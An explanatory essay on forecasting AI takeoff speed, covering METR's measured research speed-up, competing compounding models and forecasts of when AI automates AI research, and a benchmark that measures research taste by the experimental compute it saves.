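
Cotra extrapolated from METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic the day after it was published. If the roughly twofold acceleration METR found there compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

Cotra's argument holds only if AI is the main cause of the speed-up and better models keep speeding researchers up by more and more. She also says that the true speed-up of researchers could be well above or below her tenfold estimate, and she hadn't seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

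How soon superintelligence arrives depends heavily on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose it is five years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. If the pace stays constant from here, superintelligence takes 30 months. If the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, it takes about 14 months. If it doubles with every one year's worth, it takes a little over 8. The measured speed-up is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from METR's estimate which one we are in.

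Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the compounding as a loop in which more capable AI does more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, while his view of the second has changed less. A doubling of speed without a shortage of compute rules out the view that experiments were already the bottleneck, but they could become one later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case extra labour can't replace extra chips. Davidson still considers runaway progress "far from inevitable".

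Tadepalli also doubts the first condition, and suspects that more compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration. If so, the future pace depends partly on how many chips Anthropic can buy, which doesn't automatically increase as the models improve.

Lifland and colleagues largely accepted METR's figures. They now expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One of their methods keeps only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and its median date for human AI researchers becoming obsolete is February 2027. In the typical simulation it keeps, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. If AI's research taste improves by 3 standard deviations (SDs) per year of progress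 at the old pace, and progress is about twice as fast as that, AI closes a 3 SD gap to the best researcher in about six months. If it improves by only 0.5 SDs per year of progress at the old pace, closing the gap would take three years.

Even people who disagree about this now agree in part. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is still 2040.

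### What would tell the curves apart

To distinguish the rank rule from the SD rule, researchers need a unit that is meaningful both within the human range and above it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by the compute used in experiments. The system being tested gets a research problem, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI program writes the code so that coding ability doesn't affect the score. A system that matches an expert's result with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run.

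Suppose one SD of taste among human researchers is worth a factor of 1.5 in compute, both within the human range and above it. Starting from the 100th-best researcher, two more OOMs of effective compute would multiply the score by 2.6 under the SD rule and by 1.7 under the rank rule. After six OOMs, the factors would be about 19 and 3.6. If SDs were worth less higher up, the scores would reflect that too. The scores would be more useful to a forecaster than the SDs themselves, because takeoff depends on how much progress each experiment brings.

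The test isn't precise enough yet to tell the two rules apart. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, nearly a factor of four, while the rules differ by a factor of only 1.6 after two OOMs. If most of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks, Sherburn would need about 70 instead of eight to shrink the interval to a factor of 1.6. Somebody would also have to estimate effective compute without using the test scores, or the argument would be circular.

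TasteVal scores can also reach a limit. If an expert used 40 hours of computing and the shortest useful experiment takes one hour, no system can score above 40. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, and at that rate they would reach 40 in about a year.

The three-month figure also depends on how Sherburn scores the runs. Judged by the final result instead of the compute saved, the models' performance doubles every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. One measure grows sixteenfold in a year and the other less than twofold, so forecasts based on the same experiments would differ widely depending on which trend was extended. The gap may arise because the experts' results improved very little towards the end of their runs. If the second half of a run raised the result by only 2 percent, a system whose experiments were slightly better could reach the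 same point in half the time.

TasteVal gives every system a fixed problem, so it can't test whether AI chooses good problems, which is close to the skill that ronbodkin expects to improve slowly. AI's actual progress through 2028 may test that expectation sooner than any benchmark does. If AI outperforms the best AI researchers during 2027 but is still clearly worse than top experts in fields with slow feedback at the end of 2028, ronbodkin's slope of 0.5 will look much more plausible than a slope of 3.

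Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests tracking progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields, we could count how many years of progress at the old human pace the fields make in each calendar year. This measure has a human reference point and no maximum. But a low figure could mean either that the AI isn't much better than the scientists it replaced, or that it is far better but most of the time goes to slow physical steps, such as letting a furnace cool.
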